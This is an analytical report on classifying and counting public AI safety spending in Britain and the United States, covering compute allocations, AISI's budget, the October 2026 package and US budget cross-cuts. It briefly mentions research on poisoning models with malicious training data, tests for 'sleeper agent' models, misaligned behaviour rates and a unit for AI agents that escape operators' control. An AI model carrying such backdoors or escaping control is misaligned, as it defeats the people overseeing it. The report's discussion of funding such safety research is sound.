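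Safety research on Isambard-AI takes computing time that other researchers wanted, even if the government would have bought the machine anyway. Every call for time on it has been oversubscribed, according to the University of Bristol's *One year of Isambard-AI, the UK's fastest AI supercomputer*. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, also treats an AI company's computing power as limited. The model starts with 50 percent of it in capabilities research, 5 percent in safety research and 45 percent serving customers, so more for one means less for another. Gan also notes that telling safety research from capabilities research is harder than measuring computing power, which is why a count of hours without project labels isn't enough to identify spending on safety.

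The share should apply to running costs as well as the purchase price. Isambard-AI was a £225 million investment, according to University of Bristol's *Stories from a sovereign AI supercomputer*, but Alam (2025), in *Status of UK AI Supercomputing*, puts the total at more than £300 million over five years. The machine has 5,448 chips, according to University of Bristol's *Inside the UK’s most powerful AI supercomputer*. Running nonstop, they could supply 47.7 million GPU hours a year. At £300 million over five years, each hour would cost about £1.26.

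An analyst who knows the price per hour can also put a value on free computing time, which a list of cash grants would miss. *UK backs Cosine with GPU hours for sovereign AI push* (Tarre, 2026) reports that the government gave Cosine, a British start-up, 500,000 GPU hours to train a coding model. Those hours were worth roughly £630,000, all of it capabilities spending.

### What the operators disclose

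Isambard-AI served around 1,000 projects in its first year. The University of Bristol profiles ten of them, two of which are about AI safety. In one, AISI, the AI company Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute studied how much malicious text it takes to plant a hidden weakness in a model. About 250 documents were enough, almost regardless of the model's size. In the other, Geodesic Research and AISI tested whether stories about badly behaved AI make a model behave badly. The resulting paper, *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), reports that adding more positive stories to the training data cut the rate of misaligned behaviour from 45 percent to 9 percent.

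The university doesn't give hours for either study, though it does for several other projects. A finance project used 50,000 hours, a project on human movement 180,000, and a language model for Welsh, Gaelic and other British languages more than 500,000. A company working on dementia received a million. A team mapping air pollution needed two days on eight chips, or 384 hours. Because the amounts vary so much, the number of safety projects is a poor guide to safety's share of the machine. University of Bristol's *Lifting the lid on Isambard-AI, the UK’s fastest AI supercomputer* reports that almost 60 early projects together used 100,000 hours, a tenth of what the dementia company received.

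As a rough estimate, if the two safety studies had used a million hours each, together they would have taken about 4 percent of a year's capacity, or £9 million of the £225 million. Other safety projects among the 1,000 would add to that. Under the default in the table, the strict count includes none of the money and the broad count includes two tenths, or £45 million. The £45 million is probably too high, because a university choosing ten stories for the public has reason to show variety.

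Better figures almost certainly exist inside government. Alam describes a portal where officials allocate time on both British machines, see how much each project uses, and query or graph the results. Publishing one table of this data, marking which projects are safety work, would mean outsiders no longer had to guess. Until then, they can search for papers that acknowledge the machine, such as *Alignment Pretraining*. This finds projects that the operator hasn't advertised, but it doesn't show how many hours they used and misses work that led to no paper.

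The American counterpart is the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR), a pilot programme that gives researchers and teachers access to computers and data. It grew out of President Biden's executive order on safe, secure and trustworthy AI, and the pilot's first call for projects emphasised the same theme. But the first 35 projects ranged from language model safety to identifying agricultural pests, according to FedScoop's *NSF, Energy announce first 35 projects to access National AI Research Resource*. The later priorities in Columbia University's *National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR) Pilot* include cancer treatment, water and power networks, manufacturing and climate. Counting the whole programme as safety spending because of its founding order would therefore seriously overstate the amount spent on safety.

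NAIRR's computing centres record each project's usage and report it to the programme, which typically shares the figures as totals, according to terms reproduced by Granted AI. Such totals can be broken down. Allen and Taufer (2026), in *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?*, report that researchers at the most research-intensive universities used about three quarters of the time on national computing resources between 2014 and 2023. Nobody seems to have calculated the share used for safety research. The pilot has supported about 900 research teams and educators. A new $35 million operations centre is now working out how a permanent version will run, so this would be an easy time to add a question about purpose to the application form.

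Until such figures appear, an analyst can label the public project descriptions and weight each project by its allocated hours. Allocations are a second-best measure because NAIRR may cut the allocation of a project that doesn't use its time. For an unbuilt machine, the best available estimate is the share on its predecessor.

### When a test counts as safety

A test of how well a model can break into computer networks measures a capability, whoever runs it. It becomes safety work when someone uses the score to reduce a danger, for example by delaying a release until the safeguards work. A trade ministry could use the same score to promote the country's models as the best. The test can be identical in both cases, so an analyst has to look at the testing body's mandate, its publications and how others use its results.

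Ministers have described AISI's purpose in more than one way. In July 2025 a minister told Parliament that the government had set up the institute to understand the risks of advanced AI, and that it also develops ways to reduce them, according to Parallel Parliament's *AI Security Institute and Alan Turing Institute* (2025). A March 2026 answer in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) added that the institute works to ensure that AI "delivers on its potential for UK growth". Growth is a capabilities or deployment aim, so the mandate alone no longer shows whether AISI's budget should count as safety spending.

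The institute's publications and their use suggest that its work is mainly about safety. Developers learned what to guard against from the study of malicious training data. After the study of bad role models, OpenAI used Geodesic's artificial training data in its own experiments, according to the University of Bristol. On this evidence, most of AISI's budget belongs in the strict count. A body with the same mandate that mainly published rankings of domestic models would belong in the broad count at best.

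Many testing bodies will serve more than one purpose. *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* (Fist, Khan and colleagues, 2026), a report from the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, calls for CAISI to test models for biological dangers and also to inform export controls. The first is safety work and the second is largely about keeping a technological lead, so each needs its own budget line. Standards can also aim either to prevent serious harm, for example by limiting a model's help with weapons, or to serve the market, for example by letting two companies' products exchange data.

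### Security and the resilience argument

Research on protecting AI systems is often safety research too, because a successful attack can cause an accident. Lin and colleagues give the example of a hijacked self-driving car that crashes. Research on malicious training data belongs in the strict count for the same reason.

Physical protection is harder to classify. Fist and colleagues want secure data centres to stop foreign governments from stealing model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. They cite estimates of $37–50 million for a small demonstration and $277–345 million for a large facility. A thief could run a stolen model without its safeguards, so preventing theft reduces danger. It also preserves a commercial and national lead, and their report lists it with chip export controls as a way to extend that lead. Such a facility belongs only in the broad count, unless its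 operator publishes how much of the facility's time goes to safety tests.

Spending on AI for security causes the largest disagreements, because the sums are large and there is a good argument for counting them as safety spending. Fist and colleagues argue that restricting the best American models reduces risk only temporarily. Chinese and open-weight models (which anyone can download) trail the best American ones by about eight months, so an ability that one company restricts soon appears in other models. In August 2026, Fist and colleagues estimated that Chinese organisations would be able to deploy a model as good at hacking as Anthropic's Claude Mythos by the end of the year, which left about four months to prepare.

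If hospitals and power companies could repair weaknesses quickly, they add, the US government might not have had to restrict the use of Mythos. Better defences would also raise the level of danger at which governments would have to slow AI research. Starting early matters even more in biology, because attackers are held back mostly by a lack of knowledge, which AI can supply, while defenders need factories, stockpiles and sensors, which take years to build. On this view, a pound spent on defences can prevent as much harm from AI as a pound spent on a model's safeguards.

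The AI Security Institute (AISI) has acted on the same reasoning. Its *20 Systemic Safety Grant Awardees Announced* describes 20 grants of up to £200,000 each, at most £4 million in all, for research on protecting critical infrastructure and other systems that society depends on. The programme has "safety" in its name and aims to increase "societal resilience to AI-related risks".

The argument against counting this money as safety spending is that it mostly pays for deployment and doesn't change the model. A model that deceives its operators will still deceive them after a water company installs better software. The software also protects against criminals who don't use AI, so only part of its value comes from reducing AI risk. Some of the money may even fund capabilities research, since an AI tool that helps defenders find software flaws faster can do the same for attackers.

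Spending on resilience is also hard to confine to an AI budget. Fist and colleagues recommend $80 million a year for detecting new pathogens in travellers, waste water and clinics, as well as stockpiles of respirators and cleaner air in buildings. If all of that counts as AI safety, a country's safety spending could exceed its AI budget.

The argument for resilience is a convincing reason to spend the money, but not to include it in the strict count, because readers of that figure want to know how much goes to making AI systems themselves safer. Fist and colleagues also treat better model safety and greater societal resilience as separate ways to make further automation of AI research safer. Defensive spending can therefore go into the broad count if it comes from an AI budget and a document names a danger that AI creates or worsens. Otherwise it goes into neither count. The same rule applies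 to Britain's cyber and biosecurity items of October 2026.

An analyst should apply the rule to projects rather than whole headings, since one heading can cover several kinds. Under cybersecurity, Fist and colleagues propose an office that would test American AI systems for "sleeper agents", models that turn hostile when something triggers them. This is research on the models themselves, so it belongs in the strict count. They also propose using AI to find and patch flaws in widely used software before attackers exploit them, which fits the broad count. Their third proposal is to have AI translate old code into a programming language that rules out whole classes of error. They say this would save billions in security costs, so it might be worth doing even if AI made no attacker more dangerous. Its case for inclusion in the broad count is therefore the weakest of the three.

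### Regulators, training and public services

Regulators spend most of their money on writing rules, inspecting products and handling complaints. This work is not research, though regulators can prevent serious harm, sometimes more than a laboratory can. In Britain, the government wants existing regulators to oversee most AI at the point of use, according to Parallel Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025). A medicines regulator does much the same job when it checks an AI scanner as when it checks any other scanner. The cost belongs in the third category, but a study the regulator commissions on, say, loss of control over AI would count as safety research.

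Official language tends to blur the line between safety research and related work. When asked in Parliament how the government makes sure that AI develops responsibly, a minister named AISI, regulation, and a growing industry of firms that check AI products, according to Westminster Brief. All three may be useful, but only AISI is mainly a research body. Support for the checking firms is largely support for business, and an analyst who added up spending on all three would be measuring much more than safety research.

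How to classify spending on training depends on what the students go on to do. A course that teaches office workers to use a chatbot counts as deployment, the third category. Doctoral students do research, so an analyst can label their projects like any other grants. Without thesis titles, capabilities is the sensible default, because only about 3 percent of the conference papers that Roytburg and Miller searched matched safety keywords alone. Education budgets can mix all these kinds of spending. NSF's *Artificial Intelligence (AI)* sets out a $655 million request for 2026 that includes both training for future AI researchers and the development of AI systems that help people learn.

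Spending on public-sector adoption is usually the easiest to classify. If a hospital buys a working system to read X-rays, the money belongs in the third category. But contracts often combine a purchase with development work, which is capabilities research, or with a study of whether the system's failures could seriously harm patients, which is safety research. The contract's price schedule is therefore more useful than the press release for classifying the money.

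### Reporting two totals

The invented budget below, in millions of pounds, applies these rules to eight items. The testing institute's £40 million includes £4 million of resilience grants, and the supercomputer is the one from the earlier example.

| Item | Cost | Strict count | Broad count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing institute | 40 | 36 | 40 |
| Supercomputer | 100 | 4 | 6 |
| Research grants | 100 | 5 | 12 |
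| AI-based cyber defence centre | 60 | 0 | 60 |
| Secure data centre for models | 30 | 0 | 30 |
| Regulator's AI team | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| Digital skills courses | 70 | 0 | 0 |
| AI in hospitals | 80 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 500 | 45 | 148 |

Safety accounts for 9 percent of this budget on the strict count and 30 percent on the broad count. The last three items, which total £170 million, belong to neither safety nor capabilities, and leaving them out of the total would raise the figures to 14 and 45 percent. An analyst therefore has to state which items the total includes.

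The analyst should also list every item that makes up the difference between the two counts. Here the difference is £103 million: £60 million for the cyber defence centre, £30 million for the secure data centre, £7 million for grants with both labels, £4 million for resilience grants and £2 million for computing time. A reader who rejects the resilience argument can subtract the cyber centre and the resilience grants, which lowers the broad count to 17 percent.

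## Reading an announcement line by line: Britain, October 2026

On 24 October 2026, four days before the Budget, the British Treasury published the main items of its new spending on AI. It grouped them under three headings: AI security, "homegrown capability", and growth in every part of the country. The items with stated amounts add up to £621 million, of which £415 million is for AI security. Only £120 million of that, the funding for AISI, is mainly about the safety of AI systems. The rest pays for defences against diseases and hackers, and most of these defences use AI.

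The Budget document, HM Treasury's *Budget 2026* (2026), is a better starting point than a release published before it, because the release may leave things out. *Budget Bytes* (2026), a list compiled after the Budget by techUK, the technology industry's trade association, has one line that the release lacks and a larger sum for another. The table compares the release with techUK's list, in millions of pounds.

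| Line | Treasury release | techUK's list | What the money buys | Safety count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Security Institute | 120 | 120 | Tests and research on AI systems | Strict and broad |
| AI Biosecurity Lab | 100 | 100 | AI that detects biological threats | Broad |
| Other biosecurity | 65 | 65 | Disease surveillance, medical countermeasures | Broad (weak case) |
| National Cyber Shield | 60 | 60 | AI agents that defend networks | Broad |
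| Vulnerability centre | 70 | 70 | AI tools that look for weak points | Broad |
| Sovereign AI Fund | 60 | 60 | Stakes in British AI companies | Neither: capabilities |
| R&D Procurement Scheme | 60 | 80 | New products from British firms | Neither: capabilities and deployment |
| Chip Design Academy | 18 | 18 | Hardware skills | Neither: capabilities |
| AI Challenge Prize | 15 | 15 | AI products, starting with health | Neither: deployment |
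| AI Economics Institute | 23 | 23 | Research on jobs and growth | Neither |
| Local AI partnerships | 30 | 30 | Adoption by councils and businesses | Neither: deployment |
| AI Pathfinder Fund | not listed | 60 | AI projects across government | Neither: deployment |
| Total | 621 | 701 | | |

Both lists include a centre in Manchester that will train government cyber and AI experts, but neither gives its cost, so it adds nothing to either total. For the chip academy, techUK gives £18–20 million, and the table uses the lower figure.

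### The doubtful lines

Four of the five security lines fund AI for security, so whether they belong in the broad count depends on evidence of a danger from AI. That evidence is stronger for some lines than for others.

There is good evidence that the two cyber lines respond to risks from AI. The security minister, Dan Jarvis, presented the Cyber Shield in April 2026 as a defence against automated attacks, according to Computer Weekly's *UK to build ‘national cyber shield’ to protect against AI cyber threats*. Anthropic had just held back its Mythos model, which had found critical flaws that human experts and automatic tools had missed for more than two decades. The vulnerability centre followed a similar scare. Paul's *UK to build £300m AI ‘biosecurity lab’ to defend against future pandemics* reports that 32 government services went offline after OpenAI's technology found flaws in PHP, a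 programming language that many websites depend on.

The case for counting the biosecurity lines is weaker. When the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced the lab, he connected biological risks with more powerful AI, which is just enough to put the lab's £100 million in the broad count. The other £65 million is for tracking diseases and developing medical countermeasures against priority pathogens. Britain would want these even without AI, and the main reason to count them is that the Treasury put them in an AI package. Without that £65 million, the broad count drops from £415 million to £350 million.

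The R&D Procurement Scheme, which is outside the security heading, could include some safety research. It pays British firms to develop products that public bodies need, and the new money covers AI security and assurance (checking that a system works as its maker claims) as well as health and care. The Treasury's release doesn't break down the money by subject. The table excludes the scheme because most of the money will probably go to products for public services. Including all of it would add 10 or 11 percentage points to the broad share.

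The Sovereign AI Fund is easier to classify. In November 2026 it bought a stake in Agon, a start-up building a "virtual battlefield" where developers can train and test military AI, according to the Cabinet Office's *Sovereign AI and National Security Strategic Investment Fund backing British autonomous defence*. Narayan said that Agon would help make defence AI reliable and trustworthy. Some of Agon's testing may do that, but the investment is mainly meant to give Britain more capable defence systems, so it is capabilities spending.

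The AI Economics Institute belongs in neither count. It pays for research that is partly about a harm, since people may lose their jobs to AI, but those job losses would come from AI working as intended.

### Why the totals differ

Safety spending is 19 percent of the Treasury's £621 million total on the strict count and 67 percent on the broad count. With techUK's total of £701 million, the shares fall to 17 and 59 percent because that total includes another £80 million of non-safety spending, made up of the £60 million AI Pathfinder Fund and an extra £20 million for procurement.

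The Budget seems to support techUK's figure for procurement. Professional Security reports that the Budget gave the Sovereign AI Unit an additional £140 million, which matches techUK's £60 million for the fund plus £80 million for procurement. With the Treasury's earlier figure, the sum would have been £120 million.

Both lists also leave out a £40 million National Agentic Security Unit, which will investigate and respond to incidents in which AI agents go rogue. *Budget 2026* (Koopman, 2026) adds that the unit will develop ways to monitor such agents. Adding the £40 million to techUK's list brings the package to £741 million.

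This unit is harder to classify than anything in the table. Its subject, AI systems that escape their operators' control, is central to safety. But responding to incidents is mostly operational work, and the strict count covers only research. That count would include any development of new monitoring methods but not time spent on call. Until the unit publishes a work plan, its £40 million should go in the broad count only, which makes the strict share 16 percent and the broad share 61 percent. Putting the whole unit in the strict count would raise the strict share to 22 percent, a larger change than switching between the two published totals would make.

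Professional Security also reports £154 million for cyber defences, but most of this is already in the package. The figure is the sum of £60 million for the Cyber Shield, £70 million for the vulnerability centre and £24 million that Koopman lists for cyber security in hospitals, schools and local authorities. Only the £24 million is new, and the calculations here leave it out because it appears to be ordinary cyber security. Including it in the total would lower the strict share by about half a percentage point.

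Koopman's article opens with "more than £700m in funding for AI safety and British tech firms". This describes the package fairly, but a reader can't tell from it whether safety gets £600 million or £100 million.

### Which years the money covers

The AI Economics Institute is the only line with a stated sum for which the Treasury's release also gives a time period. For every other line in the table, an analyst can calculate a share of the package but not an annual budget. The first place to look for yearly figures is the Budget document's chapter on policy decisions. If they aren't there, they may appear when departments publish their spending plans.

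The missing years matter most for AISI. Its planned budget was already £60 million a year. If the extra £120 million covers the three years from 2027-28 to 2029-30, the budget rises to £100 million a year. If the institute gets it all in one year, the budget jumps to £180 million and then falls back to £60 million. Hiring permanent researchers makes sense in the first case, but in the second, buying equipment or awarding grants would be wiser.

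The table leaves out the £10 million a year for work on AI and jobs because the release gives no end date and the money may overlap with the AI Economics Institute's funding. Including three years of it would add £30 million to the package and lower the strict share by less than one percentage point.

### New money and old announcements

Governments often announce the same money more than once. Britain's Sovereign AI programme first appeared in the June 2025 spending review, with up to £500 million. In November 2025 the news site BusinessCloud reported a new Sovereign AI Unit "backed by almost £500m". In March 2026 the government listed a £500 million Sovereign AI Fund, due to launch in April, in what it called a record package for AI and quantum technology. Adding the three figures together would give about £1.5 billion, three times the real amount.

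The October release describes the fund's £60 million as "additional", a word analysts should look for. It also appears in the lines for AISI, procurement and the AI Economics Institute. techUK, which had lobbied for more AISI money, considers the funding for AI security and cyber defence new, but says the same Budget repackages existing money for quantum technology.

The Cyber Shield was announced earlier, but its funding is new. Jarvis spoke in April of "laying the groundwork" for it, and the Budget now provides £60 million for what techUK and Professional Security both call its first phase. Later phases will presumably need more money, so £60 million isn't the cost of the whole shield.

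A second kind of repetition happens when a government takes money from an existing programme and announces it under a new name. The UK government's *AI for Science Strategy* sets out up to £137 million for scientific uses of AI, and states that this comes from the £2 billion already set aside for AI between 2026 and 2030. A news story about the strategy could easily leave that out. The safest check is to keep a list with one row for each sum, and to add a row only when a document shows that the money isn't part of a sum already listed.

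### Company credits and private investment

OpenAI and Anthropic have offered the AI Biosecurity Lab up to £200 million in model credits. According to WAM's *UK to invest £100 mn in 'world first' AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026), the lab can spend these credits on using the two companies' own models. Paul's headline adds the credits to the government's £100 million for a total of £300 million.

The credits don't belong in a count of public spending, because taxpayers don't provide them. They are also hard to value, because the companies presumably set the £200 million at their own prices, while serving the models may cost them much less, and "up to" means that the lab may never use the full amount. Including the credits would raise the package to £821 million and distort both shares of the Treasury's total. AISI's share would fall from 19 to 15 percent, while the broad share would rise from 67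 to 75 percent because the credits would count as security spending.

The sums are much larger when private investment in data centres is included. The UK government's *AI to power national renewal as government announces billions of additional investment*, from November 2025, puts investment in Britain's AI sector since the government took office at more than £78 billion. It also lists new commitments by companies, such as about £100 million from the American firm Groq for its first British data centre. The whole October package is less than 1 percent of £78 billion. An analyst who treated the £78 billion as government spending would conclude that Britain spends almost nothing on safety.

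AI Pathfinder, one of the companies in that announcement, is installing £150 million of AI chips in Northamptonshire, the first step in a planned £18 billion programme. The government's £60 million AI Pathfinder Fund pays for work across government departments. A search for "AI Pathfinder" would find both the private investment and the public fund.

Joint investments need the same care. Agon's November funding round raised $70 million from all investors, including several private funds. The government's announcement doesn't give the public share, so an analyst should record that share as unknown rather than enter $70 million.

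### AISI's budget and work

AISI began in 2023 as a government taskforce on advanced AI models, with an initial £100 million, and became the AI Safety Institute that November. In February 2025 the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed it the AI Security Institute. According to Startups Magazine's *UK’s AI Security Institute to protect against AI risks to national security*, the change reflected a focus on serious risks with security implications, such as cyber attacks, fraud and weapons development. The institute would also work with the defence ministry's science laboratory.

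The new name doesn't change how to classify the institute, since research on misuse also counts as safety research. But someone who searches budget documents for "AI safety" may find the institute in 2024 and not in 2025, and could mistake the change of name for a cut.

A small cut came later. DSIT, the science and technology department that set the institute's budget, planned £66 million for 2025-26 and £60 million for each of the next four years, a fall of 9 percent before inflation. The Indian newspaper Mint gives the institute's funding as £240 million from 2025 and its annual budget as about £66 million. Both numbers are right, but the £66 million is for the year before the £240 million begins, so a reader who put them together would miss the cut. The extra £120 million more than reverses the cut, raising the four-year total by half.

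DSIT's plans show AISI as a single line, so readers need other sources to see how the money is divided between testing, the institute's own research and outside grants. The institute is best known for testing, but a testing budget doesn't guarantee that tests take place, and the budget would look the same if the institute lost access to models. For a time in 2026, the Trump administration prevented testing bodies outside the United States from examining some of the most advanced models. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*, Narayan announced on 12 October that AISI had resumed this work, including on Google's Gemini 4 Argon.

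The institute is also taking on work that isn't research. It will work with the National Cyber Security Centre and the department responsible for digital policy to develop ways of containing incidents with AI agents. In December 2026 the prime minister, Andy Burnham, asked it to publish a letter that had briefed him on the growing risks of AI. According to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*, the institute will also publish details of new international standards before the next G20 meeting, and Burnham has offered its expertise to other countries. All of this is about safety, and standards depend on research. But if advice and diplomacy took up a large part of the institute's budget, that part would belong only in the broad count.

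### The Alignment Project and other grants

AISI's largest known grant programme is the Alignment Project, which pays outside researchers to work on alignment. According to DSIT's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*, the project had more than £27 million available in February 2026 and awarded its first grants to 60 projects in eight countries. Dividing the whole sum among them would give an average of about £450,000, but the actual average was probably lower because a second round was due to open that summer.

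This research belongs in the strict count, but not all of the money is British public money. OpenAI gave £5.6 million, about a fifth of the total. That leaves at most £21.4 million from the British public, and the actual amount is lower because Microsoft, Anthropic, Amazon Web Services and several philanthropic funds also support the project. Other governments also contribute, through Australia's AI Safety Institute and the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research. DSIT's announcement gives a sum only for OpenAI's contribution.

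The British part can also be counted twice. UK Research and Innovation (UKRI) and the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which funds ambitious, high-risk research, are among the backers, so their contributions may appear in their own budgets as well as in the project's total. Whatever AISI contributes presumably comes out of its own budget. The £27 million therefore helps show where some of the money goes, but it shouldn't be added to AISI's £240 million when counting government spending.

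A smaller programme, the Challenge Fund, offers £5 million in grants of up to £200,000 each. Government Technology's *New Challenge Fund launched for AI security research* describes the fund's subjects as preventing the misuse of AI and protecting critical systems from failure. The first is safety research, but the second could be resilience work that belongs in the broad count. Including about £4 million of systemic safety grants, AISI's known programmes offer at most about £30 million of public money, a tenth of the £306 million that DSIT planned for the institute from 2025-26 to 2029-30. Further grant rounds will raise the share, but most of the budget probably pays for the institute's own staff, tests and computing.

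ARIA has a safety programme of its own, the £59 million Safeguarded AI. Its researchers want to describe an AI system's environment precisely enough for a computer to check a mathematical proof that the system's actions stay within agreed safety limits. For example, a system that manages an electricity grid might need a proof that its instructions will never overload a line. Describing the environment is the hard part, because the proof is only as reliable as that description.

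Safeguarded AI belongs in the strict count, but it is easy to miss because it is part of ARIA, a general research agency. The 2025 spending review gave ARIA at least £1 billion, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons' Out-Law News, and most of that is unrelated to AI. ARIA announced £59 million for the programme but may pay out a different amount.

### Adding Britain's other AI spending

The October package adds to a much larger programme. The 2025 spending review included £2 billion, of which £240 million is for AISI and £500 million for Sovereign AI. Most of the remaining £1.26 billion or so is probably for computing power. UKRI has a further £1.6 billion. Public money for the AI Growth Zones, areas where the government encourages companies to build data centres, is small by comparison. A commentator quoted by IT Brief UK puts it at £5 million per zone, or £25 million for the five zones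 named by January 2026.

The table adds these sums step by step, in millions of pounds. The strict count includes only AISI's existing and new funding. The broad count adds the security lines, the agentic unit, and a fifth of the £1.26 billion, because safety studies make up a fifth of the projects profiled on Isambard-AI.

| Spending included | Total | Strict count | Broad count |
|---|---|---|---|
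| October package, with the agentic unit | 741 | 120 (16%) | 455 (61%) |
| Plus the £2 billion from 2025 | 2,741 | 360 (13%) | 947 (35%) |
| Plus UKRI and growth zones | 4,366 | 360 (8%) | 947 (22%) |

Counting more spending in the total halves the strict share and cuts the broad share by almost two thirds. An unusually large share of the October package goes to security, so the package is a poor guide to how Britain generally divides its AI money.

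The bottom row could be wrong in either direction. In its January 2026 progress report on the AI action plan, the UK government describes £2 billion as the commitment for computing power alone, while Civil Service World describes it as the sum for the whole plan. If computing gets £2 billion on top of the money for AISI and Sovereign AI, the total rises to £5,106 million and the strict share falls to 7 percent. The spending review also promised up to £750 million for a supercomputer in Edinburgh. If that is also separate, the strict share is 6 percent.

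Any overlap between the budgets would raise the share. Elizabeth Greenberg, writing for the technology site Digit, reports that UKRI's £1.6 billion includes work it will do on DSIT's behalf, and some of that money may also be part of the £2 billion. If £500 million were counted in both, the total would be £3,866 million and the strict share would be 9 percent.

The strict count also omits some safety research. The table includes nothing from UKRI, although some UKRI grants surely qualify. If UKRI's safety share matched the 2.8 percent of conference papers that were about safety alone in Roytburg and Miller's search, it would add about £45 million. Safeguarded AI would add £59 million, though part of that money dates from before 2026. Adding both, and the whole agentic unit, would bring the strict count to £504 million, or 11 percent of the total.

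The strict share of Britain's planned AI spending is therefore probably between 6 and 11 percent, compared with 16 to 22 percent for the October package. Most of the remaining uncertainty comes from the computing budget and UKRI's grants. DSIT could settle the computing figure by publishing one table that shows which programmes share the £2 billion, but someone would have to read and classify the grants.

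## Following the money through official accounts: the United States

Unlike Britain, the United States publishes a single table of AI research spending across most of the government. Budget officials call this a cross-cut, because it adds up spending on one subject from many agencies' budgets. According to the National Science and Technology Council's *Supplement to the President's FY 2026 Budget Request* (2026), President Trump requested just over $2.8 billion for AI research in fiscal year 2026, which ran from October 2025 to September 2026. The supplement divides the money by agency and by field, but safety isn't one of the fields. The clearest safety item in that year's accounts is a testing centre that received $10 million.

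### How officials build the AI total

The figures come from the Networking and Information Technology Research and Development programme (NITRD), which coordinates federal research on computing, networks and software. About 20 agencies report their spending to it, and they calculate the AI total in two steps.

Each agency first assigns the whole budget of each research programme to one of 12 categories, such as AI, robotics or cyber security, according to the programme's main subject. The AI category, known as core AI, includes work on machine learning and general methods of machine vision, according to NITRD. The agency then estimates how much of its money in the other 11 categories also supports AI. For example, a $10 million robotics programme that spends $3 million on AI would appear as $10 million under robotics and add $3 million to the AI total. Adding the robotics and AI totals together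 would count that $3 million twice.

The results for three years, in millions of dollars, are as follows.

| | 2024 (actual) | 2025 (estimate) | 2026 (request) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Core AI | 2,237 | 2,357 | 1,834 |
| AI-related parts of other categories | 1,674 | 1,834 | 989 |
| Total | 3,911 | 4,191 | 2,823 |

(The figure 1,834 appears twice by coincidence.)

The estimates for the other categories are rough. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which fund medical research, account for 58 percent of the $989 million. In all three years, NIH counted 40 percent of its research on large-scale data as AI, 38 percent of its research on human-computer interaction, and 24 percent of its computing infrastructure. A count of individual projects is unlikely to produce the same percentages every year, so NIH probably applies a fixed formula.

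### Comparing a request with an estimate

The 2025 column shows what Congress appropriated, while the 2026 column shows only what the president requested. The National Science and Technology Council gives this as one reason AI research appears to fall by a third between the two years, since agencies tend to receive more than the request in priority fields. It is fairer to compare the 2026 request with the 2025 request, which NITRD puts at $3,316 million. On that basis, the total fell by 15 percent, and core AI fell by 6 percent rather than 22.

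Even this comparison is imperfect, because NITRD's older figures, which it describes as nondefence spending, include some defence offices, while the 2026 supplement has a full set of defence figures. That may partly explain why the core AI figure for 2024 is $1,789 million in the older series and $2,237 million in the newer one. Comparing a year from one series with a year from the other could therefore show a rise or fall that never happened.

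Most of the apparent cut also has little to do with AI. NIH and the National Science Foundation (NSF) account for 65 percent of it, and the president wanted to shrink both agencies' research in general. FedScoop's *House, Senate lawmakers ignore requested Trump cuts at key science agencies* reported in January 2026 that congressional appropriators had rejected a 57 percent cut to NSF and settled on $8.8 billion, slightly less than the year before.

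The supplement came out four months later, in May 2026, and still showed the president's figures. It has a footnote saying that they may not match final spending, but the summary gives the $2.8 billion figure without that warning. If NSF's AI research funding had stayed at its 2025 level, the government-wide total would be about $3.2 billion.

### Safety research without a safety line

In the supplement, the word "safety" appears mostly in passages about robots and machinery. The robotics category, for instance, includes research on how people can work beside robots without getting hurt. The description of the AI category doesn't contain the word. It presents federal AI research as a complement to industry's investments and a way to help achieve "U.S. global dominance in AI".

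The closest match is "security and resilience of AI systems", one of six areas of focus within core AI. It includes "strengthening the interpretability, controllability, and steerability of AI systems", which is safety research by almost any definition. It also includes protecting models from manipulation, which is security of AI, and countering cyber threats that use AI, which is AI for security. None of the six areas has a budget figure, and an analyst would still have to split a figure for this one three ways.

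Some safety research probably falls under the other areas. One covers standards, benchmarks and evaluation, which could include tests for dangerous capabilities, although the supplement presents this work as a way to get AI widely adopted. Another covers collaboration between people and AI, and its description mentions reducing AI's risks alongside raising productivity and protecting free speech.

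A year earlier, NITRD tied its figures for the 2025 budget to a 2019 national research plan, which included ensuring the safety and security of AI systems as one of its eight strategies. The 2026 supplement ties its figures to *America's AI Action Plan*, which the Trump administration released in July 2025, and "safety and security" has become "security and resilience". NITRD's 2025 examples of core AI also included security problems unique to AI, such as the "ability to exploit flaws in an AI system's goals", which is close to what alignment researchers study. The 2026 wording instead has "model manipulation", which suggests an outside attacker more than a flaw in the system's own goals.

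The new wording doesn't show that any money has moved. A university group that studies interpretability could hold the same grant under both descriptions. The change matters more for future grants, because applicants and reviewers will consult these priorities when deciding what to propose or fund.

The National Science and Technology Council's *NITRD and NAIIO Supplement to the President's FY2025 Budget* (2024) had a separate table for the National AI Research Institutes, a group of university centres for which agencies requested $72 million that year. The 2026 supplement calls the institutes an important investment but gives no amount and refers readers to NSF's website.

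### NSF's two totals

NSF publishes its own AI total, which doesn't match the cross-cut. NSF's total for its 2026 request is $655 million, while the cross-cut shows $517 million. The request is 3 percent higher than the agency's 2024 plan in NSF's figures, but 37 percent lower than its actual 2024 spending in the cross-cut.

NSF notes under its table that the funding "may have overlap with other topics and programs". A project on chips for AI, for example, might also appear in a total for microelectronics. The AI figure therefore shows how much of NSF's work involves AI, but adding it to NSF's totals for other technologies would count some money twice. The figure also covers education and shared infrastructure, including the National AI Research Resource.

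The breakdown by directorate is more informative than the total. Between the 2024 plan and the 2026 request, AI funding in the computer science directorate fell from $342 million to $285 million, while in biology it rose from $20 million to $50 million and in the earth sciences from $2 million to $24 million. Much of the new money will probably pay for using AI in those sciences. Research on making AI systems safe is more likely to come from computer scientists, so the same total may now fund less of it. NSF lists the "explainability and robustness" of AI decisions as one of about a dozen subjects it will support, but doesn't give an amount.

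### One testing centre, six figures

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is the closest American equivalent of Britain's AISI. It is part of NIST, the federal standards agency, and was called the AI Safety Institute under President Biden. Because it is small and has its own budget, its money is easier to follow than the money for a research theme spread over 20 agencies.

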